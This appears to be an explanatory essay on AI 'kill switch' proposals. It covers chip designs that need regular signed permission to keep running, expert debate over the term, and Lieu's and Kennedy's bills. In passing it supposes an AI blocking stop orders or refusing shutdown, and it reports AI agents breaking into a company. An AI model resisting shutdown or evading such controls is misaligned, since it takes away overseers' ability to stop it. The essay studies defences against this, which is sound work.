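If a chip runs until it receives an order to stop, an AI or an attacker can keep it running by blocking the order. Requiring regular permission to keep running removes this weakness, because the chip stops when messages are blocked. An attacker would have to forge the permission instead, which engineers can make very difficult by adding a digital signature and a timestamp to each message to guard against fake messages and the reuse of old ones.

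The disadvantage is that chips would also stop by accident. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, and each message has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost. The chips need 144 million messages a day:

100,000 × 60 × 24 = 144,000,000

About 144 of these messages would go missing, and each loss would stop a chip for no good reason. Stopping a chip only after it misses three messages in a row would prevent nearly all of these random stops, but it would also make shutdown slower. It wouldn't help if the sender's network failed, because every chip would then miss its messages at the same time. Waymo's cars had a similar problem when a power cut made many of them request permission at once. A government with this system would also have to guard the transmitter extremely well, since anyone who seized it could stop every chip that depended on it.

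Vermeer called applying any of these methods worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do". For the worst cases, he has explored using AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea he treats as far more speculative. These agents would have to be easier to control than the system they were chasing.

### Whether "switch" is the wrong word

The experts Hall interviewed disagreed more about the term "kill switch" than about the methods. Nitzberg compared the idea to one big switch that shuts off all the machines in a factory. He thought such a switch was more an aspiration than a reality for AI, partly because people would have to decide when to use it, perhaps before they knew enough.

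Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. A company has to decide in advance which of these it will use and when. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, went further, calling the idea of a single switch reductive because so many connected technologies are involved. Kahana and Baker both wanted better monitoring.

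Vermeer worried that a company might not use a working kill switch, because shutting down a system costs it money and may help its competitors. That is a reason to let someone else order the shutdown, which Lieu's bill would do and Kennedy's would not. But an official might shut down a system for political reasons, or hesitate because a shutdown would be unpopular.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu's bill does answer these questions. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, the measures range from suspending an account to a full shutdown, and four kinds of incident allow an order. The list of incidents is the least satisfactory answer, because "loss of control" could cover almost anything.

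Baker's criticism applies better to speeches about kill switches than to the House bill, whose text is closer to Kahana's list of actions than to a single switch. The name may still cause trouble, because a politician who believes that one switch exists may see no need to pay for monitoring or backups. But the bill would have attracted much less support if it had been named after "graduated deployment corrections", the phrase in its text.

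### Looking for the trope in the bills

These laws and proposals give duties to companies, officials and data-centre operators, and they apply to computers, accounts and chips. None of them depends on confusing an AI or persuading it of anything. The House bill treats interference with a shutdown instruction as grounds for a government order, so it evidently allows for an AI that does not agree to shut down. Someone still has to persuade a company to lose money, or a minister to disconnect a service that voters use.

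Journalists did refer to science fiction. Fox News wrote of a Senate grappling with "Terminator" fears, and *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026) also named the film in its headline, above a summary in which Republican leaders called the fearmongering a hoax. These headlines are evidence of how journalists described the debate, but not of where the senators got their views. Kennedy's and Paul's arguments on September 16 were about companies, prescriptions and the need for more study. The senators also had a real and recent reason to worry, because AI agents had broken into a company two months earlier.

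*Terminator 2* and *WarGames* would be odd inspirations for a kill switch, because in both films turning the computer off risks a nuclear war.

The proposals do resemble the trope in one way, because both reflect the hope that a single decisive act will end the danger. This is clearest in the name "kill switch" and in Kennedy's emergency button. But factories had emergency stops long before Kirk met Nomad in *Star Trek*, and Nitzberg used a factory to explain the idea. Someone who had seen a worker stop a conveyor belt with a red button could imagine the same for AI without having seen *Star Trek*.
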